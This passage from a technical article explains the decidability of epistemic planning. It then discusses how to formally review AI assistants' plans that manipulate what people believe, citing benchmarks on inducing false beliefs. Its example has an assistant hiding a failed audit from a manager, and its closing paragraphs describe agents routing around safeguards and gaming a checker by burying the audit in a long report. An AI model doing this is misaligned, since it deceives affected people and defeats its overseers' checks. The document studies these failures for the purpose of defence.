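| 2 | (2, 1), (2, 3), (4, 3), (4, 5) | "Bill does not know" leads to state 3 | no |
| 3 | (2, 3), (4, 3) | none | no |

In state 3, Anne knows that Bill has 3, but Bill still cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4. The other true announcements don't change any state. So every plan ends in one of these three states, and Bill can never learn Anne's number.

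In the two generals problem, each message adds a world, so there is no limit to the number of states. Even so, Bolander lists common knowledge of the attack as a goal that no plan can reach. The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every action, and rules out the goal. Here the invariant is that some chain of links leads from the actual world to a world where the first general has not decided to attack.

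*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* shows that if no action changes any facts, an agent who knows something about the facts still knows it after every later action. If the daughter already knows about the parcel and the goal is for her not to know, the reviewer can use this invariant to reject the goal without any search.

However, if a proof system proves only true claims and a program can check its proofs, it will miss some cases where no plan exists. Otherwise, one could search for a plan and for a proof that none exists at the same time. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would make plan existence decidable, but it is undecidable.

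### Storing numbers in chains of worlds

The undecidability proofs translate a problem already known to be undecidable into epistemic planning. In 2011, Bolander and Andersen translated Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using three agents and actions that change facts. Aucher and Bolander's *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013) showed that two agents are enough, even when no action changes facts.

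They used two-counter machines. Such a machine has two counters, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions of four kinds:

- add 1 to a counter
- go to another instruction
- if a counter is 0, go to another instruction, and otherwise subtract 1 from it
- halt

Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever halts when both counters start at 0.

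The translation has to store three numbers: the two counters and the number of the current instruction. Each becomes a chain of worlds that starts at the actual world. The version below adapts Aucher and Bolander's construction for a single agent. It stores the number 2 like this:

```
actual → o → o → o → end
```

Each world marked o also has a link to itself, but the end has no outgoing links. The number n is represented by n + 1 worlds marked o, plus the end. Each chain has its own identifying fact, so an action can treat the three chains differently.

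To add 1, an action splits the last o into two copies. It has these events for the chain:

| Event | Where it can occur | Its links |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | every o except the last | to itself and to "first copy" |
| First copy | the last o | to itself and to "second copy" |
| Second copy | the last o | to itself and to "end" |
| End | the end | none |

Because the last o has a link to itself, product update gives its first copy a link to its second copy. Only the second copy has a link to the end, so the chain is now one world longer. (The actual event links to "keep" and "first copy", which makes this work for the number 0 as well.)

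An action subtracts 1 by omitting the event for the end, which removes that world. The action's event for the last o has no outgoing links, so the last o becomes the new end.

The preconditions identify these worlds by their links. As in the hardness proof for verification, K_a ⊥ is true only at a dead end, which here is the end of the chain. M_a K_a ⊥ ("a considers a dead end possible") is true only at the last o. A counter is 0 when the first o in its chain is also the last, and a formula at the actual world can test this.

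Each instruction except "halt" becomes an action that is applicable only when the third chain has the right length. An instruction that tests a counter becomes two actions, one for when the counter is 0 and one for when it is not. Only one action is applicable at a time, so a plan has to follow the machine step by step. The goal is for the third chain's length to represent the number of the "halt" instruction. A plan therefore exists if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided plan existence would also decide halting.

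Aucher and Bolander also conclude that model checking is undecidable if the formula language has an operator for repetition, because a single formula can then state that the goal is false after any number of the available actions. Checking a fixed plan, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete.

### How few agents are enough

The agent in this construction has contradictory beliefs at the end of each chain, but undecidability does not depend on those contradictions. Aucher and Bolander's results cover the following combinations of axioms, for actions that change no facts.

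| Axioms that hold for each agent | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| none | undecidable | undecidable |
| T | undecidable | undecidable |
| 4 | undecidable | undecidable |
| T and 4 | undecidable | undecidable |
| 4 and 5 | decidable | undecidable |
| T, 4 and 5 (S5) | decidable | undecidable |

The row for 4 and 5 also covers KD45, the usual logic of belief, so a single agent's planning problem is decidable with either of the usual logics. When an agent knows what it knows and what it does not know, every nested statement about its own knowledge is equivalent to one of depth 1. With finitely many facts, only finitely many states remain after merging, so a search eventually runs out of new ones.

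A second agent removes this limit, because "a knows that b knows that a knows" does not reduce to anything simpler. S5 links run in both directions, so formulas could no longer tell the beginning of a plain chain from its end. Aucher and Bolander replace each world of the chain with a group of three and alternate the two agents' links, so that formulas can distinguish the two directions.

A short list of actions doesn't make the problem decidable either. Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber proved in 2018 that two S5 agents, three actions and six facts are enough to make it undecidable. In their construction, which Bolander and colleagues present in their 2020 survey, the actions and the goal are fixed and only the initial state varies. No algorithm can decide for every initial state whether a plan exists.

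The proof uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its two neighbours. The epistemic state is a row of worlds with alternating links, like the states in Anne and Bill's puzzle. Five facts encode which of 18 symbols a cell contains. A sixth is true in every second world, so a formula can distinguish a cell's left neighbour from its right. One action updates all the cells, and the other two shift the symbols along the row. The shifts are necessary because the goal formula has a fixed depth, so it can only check for the final pattern near the actual world.

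### What the conditions mention

Bolander and colleagues classify planning tasks by the modal depth of their preconditions and postconditions. With the result from 2026, every case now has an answer:

| Preconditions | No change of facts | Propositional postconditions | Postconditions about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Depth 1 | undecidable (2026) | undecidable | undecidable |
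| Depth 2 or more | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

When actions can change facts, conditions deeper than 1 add no expressive power, because new facts can record what agents know. Suppose an action has the precondition K_a K_b p. One extra public action sets a new fact q to the truth value of K_b p in each world, and a second sets a new fact r to the truth value of K_a q. The original action can then use the propositional precondition r. Further new facts force the planner to take these steps in the right order. After this translation, preconditions are propositional and postconditions have depth 1. A similar translation instead moves all the knowledge into preconditions of depth 1.

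The problem is decidable when all conditions are propositional, even though the states can grow forever, as they do for the generals. Each world of a later state is an initial world followed by a string of events. Whether the next event can occur in a world depends only on the facts in that world, and there are finitely many combinations of facts. For the generals there are five. If the first general has decided to attack, the messenger is with either general or lost. If he has not, the messenger is still with him or lost.

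A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can therefore read such a string and determine which facts hold at the end. Another automaton can read two strings side by side and test whether an agent has a link between them. Combining automata like these according to the structure of the goal produces one that accepts exactly the working plans. If it accepts nothing, no plan exists. Otherwise, one can use it to find a shortest plan or determine whether there are infinitely many.

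This method can be extremely slow. In their 2015 paper on complexity, Bolander and colleagues cite a time bound of d + 1 stacked exponentials for goals of modal depth d.

The automaton method fails when preconditions mention knowledge, because whether an event can occur then depends on other worlds. According to the 2020 survey, the plan existence problem is NP-complete with only public announcements and decidable with only propositional actions, but undecidable if a task can include both, even when the announcements have depth 1.

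A task with both propositional actions and public announcements can imitate any action with a precondition such as K_a p. A propositional action first makes two copies of every world, one where a new fact q is true and one where it is false. A public announcement of q ↔ K_a p then deletes every copy where q and K_a p have different truth values. The original action can now use q as its precondition. Bolander and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the two kinds of action, since only propositional actions can make the state grow and only public announcements can test what agents know.

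### The last open case

The 2020 survey left open the case in which preconditions have depth 1 and no action changes a fact. Without changes of fact, knowledge can't be stored in new facts, and the known proofs for such actions needed preconditions of at least depth 2. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Antonis Achilleos proved this case undecidable by translating a puzzle about matching strings into a planning problem.

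The puzzle, Post's correspondence problem, starts from a set of blocks, each with a string of 0s and 1s at the top and another at the bottom. The task is to place blocks side by side so that the whole top row reads the same as the whole bottom row. Any block can appear any number of times. For example:

| Block | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The sequence A, C, B, C is a solution, because both rows then read 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every set of blocks whether a solution exists.

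In the translation for a single agent, two branches of worlds lead away from the actual world, one for the top row and one for the bottom. Each world in a branch stands for one symbol. Actions cannot change facts, so they cannot write a symbol into an existing world. Each branch therefore ends in a small loop of two worlds, one marked 0 and one marked 1, with links that allow any sequence of 0s and 1s.

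A plan has two stages. In the first, each action adds a block by copying worlds out of the loops to spell the block's top string at the end of one branch and its bottom string at the end of the other. The action keeps the loops so that later blocks can be added. A separate action then deletes the loops, after which no action can add another block.

The second stage tests whether the rows match. The action "remove 0" deletes the last symbol of both branches if both are 0, and "remove 1" does the same for 1. If either branch ends in a different symbol or is already empty, the action leaves a permanent sign of failure. The goal is to have added at least one block and emptied both branches without failing.

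For the blocks above, a working 14-action plan adds A, C, B and C, deletes the loops, and then, reading the row backwards, removes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1.

Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because they only have to check what is one link away. During the first stage, for example, the last symbol in a branch has a link to an extra world marked "end", and earlier symbols do not. A missing link to another extra world marks failure, which is permanent because product update never restores a missing link.

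The proof also works for two S5 agents if their links alternate along each branch and a separator follows every symbol. The plan must then also remove nine separators, which brings it to 23 actions. Achilleos proves that the problem is undecidable for a single agent when the links satisfy no conditions, and when they satisfy T and either symmetry or axiom 4.

The exception is again a single agent who satisfies axiom 5. After merging, an action can only delete worlds from an S5 agent's state, because no fact changes. A shortest plan deletes at least one world at each step, so it has no more steps than the initial state has worlds. An algorithm can guess a plan within that length and check it quickly, which puts the problem in NP.

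The problem is also NP-hard, because satisfiability reduces to it. Given a propositional formula, the initial state has one world for each variable, and each world has an action that deletes it. The goal is the formula with each variable replaced by "the agent considers this variable's world possible". Choosing which worlds to delete is then the same as choosing which variables to make false.

### Classes with a guaranteed answer

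For the following classes, an algorithm can confirm that no plan exists as well as that one does. Each class allows any number of agents unless the table says otherwise.

| Restriction on the task | Cost of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Public announcements only | NP-complete |
| Chains with propositional preconditions, no change of facts | NP-complete |
| Separable actions, no change of facts | NP-complete |
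| One agent with axiom 5, preconditions of depth at most 1, no change of facts | NP-complete |
| Separable actions that can change facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional preconditions, no change of facts | PSPACE-complete |
| A limit on the length of the plan | PSPACE-complete |
| Propositional preconditions and postconditions | decidable, with a tower of exponentials as the time bound |

An action is separable if the preconditions of any two of its events contradict each other. Public announcements are separable because they have only one event. Reading the letter while another agent watches is also separable, because one of its two events requires p and the other requires ¬p. The private announcements in the two-announcement plan are not separable, because their "nothing happens" event can occur in every world.

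At most one event of a separable action can occur in each world, so the number of worlds never grows. This keeps planning decidable even if the preconditions are about knowledge. A reviewer can check whether an action is separable by comparing its events' preconditions in pairs. If the actions also don't change facts, each useful action deletes a world or a link, so a shortest plan cannot have more steps than the total number of worlds and links in the initial state.

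In 2015, Bolander and colleagues placed the class in the sixth row of the table in EXPSPACE. The following year, Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber showed that it is PSPACE-complete. Both results use the fact that actions in this class commute and eventually stop having an effect when repeated, so a plan reduces to how many times each action is performed. For an action with 10 events and a goal of depth 6, this number never has to exceed a million. The later algorithm saves memory by checking the plan with each count stored as a number, which takes at most seven digits in this example, instead of writing out every repetition.

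A task that the table doesn't cover can still have an easy answer. For example, the automaton method in the last row handles only goals built from K operators, so it doesn't apply to the generals' goal of common knowledge, but the invariant is enough to determine whether a plan exists.

### Correct plans that are too long to check

Undecidability also affects the length of plans that do exist. For any computable function of a task's size, even a tower of exponentials, some task has a plan, but its shortest plan is longer than the function's value. Otherwise, an algorithm could compute that value, check every plan up to that length, and answer "no" if none worked, which would decide plan existence.

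In classical planning with n facts, a shortest plan has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions, because there are 2ⁿ possible states and a shortest plan never visits the same one twice. In epistemic planning, the number of possible states may be infinite, so this argument fails.

The two-counter machines show how a short description can force a long plan. The following instructions double a number by moving it from counter A to counter B:

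```
1  if A is 0, go to 5; otherwise subtract 1 from A
2  add 1 to B
3  add 1 to B
4  go to 1
```

Doubling the number n this way takes 4n + 1 steps. One program adds 1 to A, doubles the result 20 times by moving it back and forth between the counters, and then halts. It has 82 instructions, which become 101 actions in the planning task. Only one action is applicable at a time, so the task has exactly one plan, which has 4,194,321 steps. In the final state, one chain alone has more than a million worlds.

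A computer could still check that plan, and classical planning also has tasks with exponentially long plans. But some machines run far longer than this one before they halt, and no computable function of a program's length bounds their running time. The corresponding plans are correct, and the checking procedure would eventually accept them, but they can be too long for any computer to store.

Because plan existence is undecidable in general, a planner that always stops will get some tasks wrong unless it sometimes answers "don't know". The planning competition's ambiguous `null` output allows for that answer. A reviewer who receives `null` would therefore want to know which method produced it and whether that method is complete for that class of task.

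### What a bounded search certifies

If a search checks every plan of up to 20 actions and none works, then any working plan needs more than 20 actions. Bolander and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan exists within a length limit is PSPACE-complete, like checking a single plan, provided that the limit is small enough to write out a plan of that length. In practice the search can still take much longer than one check. With five actions there are almost ten million sequences of length 10, although merging bisimilar states may leave far fewer states to explore.

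The result alone does not rule out plans of 21 actions. They can be ruled out if the search found no new states at its last step, as in Anne and Bill's puzzle, or if the task belongs to a class with a known limit on the length of a shortest plan and the search went at least that far.

A reviewer often needs only the limited claim. If the daughter's birthday is on Saturday and the family can exchange only a few messages before then, it doesn't matter whether she could work out the secret after a thousand. An algorithm can always settle, in principle, whether she can find out within 12 actions, but it may not be able to settle whether she can ever find out.

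In epistemic planning, it is risky to conclude that a task has no plan because a simplified version has none. In classical planning, when conditions only require facts to be true, removing a precondition never makes a goal harder to reach, so if the simplified task has no plan, neither does the original. In epistemic planning, preconditions also affect what agents learn. Agents learn p from a public announcement of p only because p is the announcement's precondition. If that precondition is removed, they learn nothing, and a goal that was reachable in one step in the original task may become impossible.

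Every claim that no plan exists also depends on the list of available actions. If someone adds an action to the list, a plan that worked before still works, but a plan may now exist where there was none. In Anne and Bill's puzzle, Bill can never learn that Anne has 4 as long as the two can only announce whether they know each other's numbers. If Anne can also announce her own number, she can tell him in one action that she has 4.

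## Reviewing AI plans that work through people's beliefs

An AI assistant that plans to brief one person, or to keep something from another, usually writes its plan in prose. Someone has to turn that plan into a formal model before the methods above can be used to check it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well language models handle the planning and the translation.

### Steering what characters see

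Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can get characters to believe specific things without talking to them. The model directs characters and objects between rooms, and characters believe only what they have seen. For example, the goal may be for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The last step is a private change of fact, like the moved block described earlier.

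The 600 tasks set each of 120 goals in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. In 440 tasks, the goal included a false belief. For comparison, 40 people recruited online each did 15 tasks by dragging and dropping, after passing two practice tasks. The models also took a version in which they only answered questions about what characters believe at the end of a story. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for the 440 false-belief tasks.

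| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Human participants | about 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants. On the 160 tasks that involved only true beliefs, people scored about 89% and GPT-5 about 88%, based on the published variances, which is not a significant difference. All models did better with true beliefs than with false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for alignment. But GPT-5 did only slightly better with true beliefs, and the experiment tested what models can do when instructed, not whether they would deceive unprompted.

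The human baseline comes from paid volunteers who attempted each task once, and people with more expertise or motivation might do better. The characters go wherever the model sends them, which real people would not. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

### Acting on what partners know

In *EnactToM* (2026), Juneja, Lu and colleagues had language models control teams of agents in a simulated 3D house. Each agent has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. A goal might be that a bowl is on a table and that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows it is there. A task counts as solved if the physical part of the goal holds at the end. The researchers test the knowledge part separately by asking each agent what another agent knows.

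They generated 300 tasks, half "standard" and half "hard", and ran each evaluated task three times. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three runs, yet they answered the knowledge questions correctly 45.0% of the time on average. These two figures use different measures, so the next table gives the single-run success rate for both, averaged over the seven models.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
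|---|---|---|
| Physical goal reached | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Knowledge questions answered | 19.1% | 45.0% |

The gap between answering and acting is therefore large on the hard tasks and absent on the standard ones. The hard tasks came from a generator whose examples were mostly tasks that current models had failed, so selection partly explains the low scores. The published error margins are consistent with about 40 tasks per split, not 150, and the results include no human scores.

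Reviewers can learn more from the individual failures. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In one, only agent 0 knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on. The agent worked on other jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone, and by then a partner had put the frame on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammate who needed to know. Plans with gaps like these can look complete in prose because they include every physical step.

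### Compiling knowledge goals for a classical planner

Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues confirm that it has a solution. Classical planners cannot read K operators, so a program first replaces them with ordinary facts, much as Muise and colleagues do. Let p mean "the bowl is on the table", and let the goal include K₀ K₁ p. Agent 1 is in the room with the table and can send agent 0 two messages. The program then does the following:

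1. It creates a separate fact for each piece of knowledge: "1 knows p", "0 knows p" and "0 knows that 1 knows p".
2. It adds an "observe" action, which makes "1 knows p" true if p is true.
3. It adds "inform" actions that require "1 knows p". One makes "0 knows p" true, and another makes "0 knows that 1 knows p" true. Each uses up one message.
4. It replaces K₀ K₁ p in the goal with "1 knows p" and "0 knows that 1 knows p".

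Fast Downward, a classical planner, then searches for a plan. In the plan Juneja and colleagues give, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, observes it, tells agent 0 that it is there, and then tells agent 0 that it knows this.

The planner treats the new facts as unrelated labels. In this example, the last message alone would be enough, so agent 0 could "know that 1 knows p" without "knowing p", which is impossible in an epistemic state where K means knowledge. A listener who hears p from agent 1 could also work out that agent 1 knows p, but the compiled task requires a second message for this. If the goal required both facts and agent 1 had only one message, the planner would find no plan, although a single announcement would achieve the goal.

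Like Muise and colleagues' translation, the compilation can miss a leaked secret, because agent 0 might infer p without the label "0 knows p" becoming true. The planner also has access to every agent's private information, so its plan can rely on an agent to send a message that the agent has no reason to send. Finding a plan therefore doesn't show that it is implicitly coordinated in the sense defined earlier.

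It also doesn't show that the task is physically possible, so the researchers have agents try each task with all private information revealed. When they left out this test, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

### Reasoning about knowledge or recognising a puzzle

A model that gives the right answer about who knows what may have worked it out or just recognised a familiar puzzle. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tried to separate the two with 1,400 puzzles like the muddy children. They varied the story and what the agents can see independently. The story is either a classic or a new one, for example about gymnasts who don't know whether they have reached a final, and each of the ten agents sees either everyone else or only a random selection of the others. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) had already turned DEL problems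 into text for testing language models.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and reach 1 when every answer is right.

| Model | Classic story, sees all others | New story, sees all others | Classic story, sees some | New story, sees some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
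| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

(Five other models did no better than chance on the basic muddy children puzzle, so the main comparison leaves them out.)

When every agent sees all the others, changing the story makes almost no difference to the models' performance, so they are not just repeating a memorised text. But one simple formula solves all of those puzzles by giving the round in which each agent finds out. When agents see only some of the others, the formula no longer works, and the model has to eliminate possible worlds. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns. The puzzles with limited visibility are also harder, which could explain part of the drop in performance, but they are still small. At least eight of the ten agents have the property in question, which leaves 56 possible worlds at the start, so a short program can go through them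 all and always get the right answer.

A formal model can also help a language model reason. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 stories about characters who move objects and talk to each other, and used a DEL simulator to compute what each character believes after every sentence. They then trained a scoring model to recognise correct belief updates. A small language model writes many step-by-step solutions to each question, and the scores determine which answer to use. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, this raised accuracy from 47.4% to 81.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 75.1% to 84.5% for Qwen3-4B. Taking the most common answer without the scores did not help.

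The scoring model only estimates whether a step is right, so a high score is weaker evidence than product update. Newer methods have since solved this benchmark, Hi-ToM. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the language model turn each story into symbolic events and then reconstruct the characters' nested perspectives. With GPT-5.4, this method answers every question correctly.

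Both methods depend on rules about who notices and believes what. In Hi-ToM, for example, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. The benchmark supplies these rules, but the reviewer of a plan involving real people has to find out what they are.

### A plan for two approvals

Suppose an AI assistant proposes this plan to get a contract signed:

> Brief Nadia on the new supplier, including its failed security audit. Leave the audit out when contacting Omar. Then ask both managers to approve the contract.

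The agents are the assistant and two managers, Nadia (n) and Omar (o). Let f mean "the supplier failed its audit". The assistant knows f, but at first neither manager knows whether f is true. Nadia will approve anyway because she thinks the supplier has since fixed the problem.

Next, the reviewer states who notices each step. Nadia learns f from the briefing, but the plan doesn't specify what Omar notices. He may be unaware of the briefing, see a meeting in Nadia's calendar without knowing its subject, or know that Nadia is getting the audit result. The plan also doesn't specify whether he sees her approval before giving his own. We assume that approvals appear in a shared system and that hers comes first.

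The reviewer then writes down the goal and the belief states that the plan must not produce:

```
goal         Nadia has approved ∧ Omar has approved
forbidden 1  f ∧ K_o ¬f
             Omar wrongly believes that the supplier passed
forbidden 2  K_n f ∧ K_o ¬K_n f
             Omar wrongly believes that Nadia does not know of a failure
forbidden 3  Omar has approved ∧ ¬K_o f
             Omar has approved without knowing of the failure
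```

The reviewer can check the third condition without any calculation, because the plan succeeds only if Omar approves while unaware of the failed audit. If Omar is entitled to know about the audit, the reviewer can reject the plan at once. But people are not entitled to know every fact that is withheld from them. If Nadia had instead learned about a colleague's illness, the reviewer might drop the third condition and check only the first two.

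Those two depend on what Omar reads into Nadia's approval. Suppose he assumes that she would never approve a supplier she knew had failed. In the event model, her approval then has two events, one without a precondition, which actually occurs, and one with the precondition ¬K_n f. Omar has links only to the second. Product update gives these results once he has seen her approval:

| What Omar notices of the briefing | What he believes about the audit | Forbidden 1 | Forbidden 2 |
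|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | unsure | no | yes |
| A meeting that may be about something else | unsure | no | yes |
| That Nadia learns the audit result | the supplier passed | yes | yes |
| The same, but he reads nothing into her approval | unsure | no | no |

In the third row, Omar considers two worlds possible after the briefing. The supplier failed in one and passed in the other, and Nadia knows the result in both. He thinks she could approve only if the supplier passed, so her approval convinces him that it did. Nobody has told him anything false or mentioned the audit to him. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would miss his false belief, but the test described earlier, which checks for false beliefs after every step, finds it as soon as Nadia approves.

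The states in this example never have more than five worlds, so the calculation takes no time. Most of the review consists of decisions that the checker cannot make:

| Question | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Whose beliefs matter? | a person |
| Who notices each step? | a person, using evidence such as calendars and access rights |
| Which belief states are forbidden? | a person |
| Can each step be carried out in the model? | the checker |
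| Does any step produce a forbidden state? | the checker |
| What will Omar conclude from Nadia's approval? | a person |
| Would Omar approve if he knew about the audit? | a person, ideally by asking him |
| Is it acceptable to withhold the audit from him? | a person |

If the reviewer can't find out what Omar will notice, the plan has to pass in every version.

The checker can also show whether a plan depends on someone not knowing something. Suppose the reviewer thinks Omar would refuse if he knew about the audit, and so gives his approval the precondition ¬K_o f. The reviewer then reruns the check after adding a first step in which Omar learns f. His approval is no longer applicable, so the original plan works only because he doesn't know f. If the reviewer instead thinks Omar would approve anyway, and leaves out the precondition, the plan still works with the extra step, so getting his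 approval doesn't require hiding the audit from him.

### From prose to a formal model

The assistant's three-sentence plan can be formalized in several ways. "Ask both managers" could mean separately or in turn. If Omar doesn't see Nadia's approval before deciding, the false belief about the audit never arises. "Leave the audit out" is not an action, so a translator could make it a condition on the final state, make it a condition on every state, or omit it, and each choice leads to a different check.

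Some translation methods do not represent who notices what. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes how a language model can turn a prose plan into input for NuSMV, a standard model checker. Facts become variables, the opening situation becomes the initial state, and actions become transitions with preconditions and effects. The resulting models contain no links for agents, so all versions of Nadia's briefing would look the same.

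The measured reliability of translation into PDDL, the standard language for classical planning problems, varies widely with the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models translated goals written by video game testers. Every model was right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and the limits of the game's formal description. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

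One likely reason for the difference is how much the model has to invent. The game testers' goals only had to fit an existing description of the game. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*. GPT-4o translated stories into PDDL, a program tracked the facts, and GPT-4o then answered questions about the characters' beliefs and goals. It answered 88.3%, 88.8% and 80.0% of the questions correctly on three benchmarks when given a prewritten description of the possible actions, but 74.9%, 78.9% and 69.7% when it had to write that description itself. This suggests that a reviewer should supply a fixed library of action types, such as those in EPDDL, and have the language model only choose among them.

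Even then, a mistranslation can go unnoticed. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o classified a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of an object. The program could not apply "open" to a location, so it ignored the later steps without an error message and based its final answer on a record in which the character had never seen inside any cabinet. If a translator lost Nadia's briefing this way, the checker would find no false belief about what she knows, and the plan would look safer than it is.

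Small error rates also add up. If a model translates each statement correctly 96% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all of a ten-statement plan right only about 66% of the time. None of these studies measures translation into event models, where the translator also has to get every agent's links right.

Writing the formal version first may be safer. When Juneja and colleagues let a language model begin with the prose description of a task, it often added requirements that PDDL cannot express, such as that the agents "should feel satisfied with the arrangement". Writing the formal goal first and deriving the prose from it solved the problem. A reviewer could ask an AI system to submit its plans in the same way. But the system would then also describe who notices what, so the reviewer would need to verify those statements independently.

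### The case for a formal check and the case against

The main argument for checking a plan is that a language model's confidence in it is weak evidence that it works. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models planning tasks in prose and checked every action against a hidden formal model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, and 40% when it acted step by step. When no plan existed, the models noticed in fewer than 10% of attempts. The tasks were classical planning problems without goals about knowledge, and at least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and fairly old. Still, the results support testing the plan itself rather than trusting the explanation that comes with it.

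A language model is also a poor substitute for the checker, since the models in Gabay and colleagues' study did badly with 56 possible worlds. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining wrong answers in their own study and found that 27 came from faulty reasoning about what characters believed or wanted, even though the record of facts was correct. This kind of mistake does not occur in product update. Formalising a plan is also useful because someone has to decide what Omar will notice, which the prose version can leave open.

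The argument against relying on the checker is that it handles the easy part. In the example of the two managers, a person has to supply everything the verdict depends on, and some of that is guesswork. If a guess is wrong, people may still trust the verdict more because it is precise, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. They also rate the evidence for seven of the nine main claims in their review as very low in certainty, so nobody yet knows how much formal checks improve the safety of AI plans in practice.

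The model also leaves out much of how people influence each other. It cannot represent that Omar is tired, that he is afraid to delay his boss's project, or that he is 70% sure of something. A plan that gets his approval by pressuring him can pass every test for false beliefs, because all his beliefs may be true.

Finally, an AI may revise a rejected plan so that it passes the check without fixing the problem. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The assistant could respond to a rejection by sending Omar a report with the audit on page 58. If the model treats "Omar receives the report" as an event that teaches him everything in it, K_o f becomes true and the third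 condition no longer rules the plan out, even though Omar may sign without having read that page.
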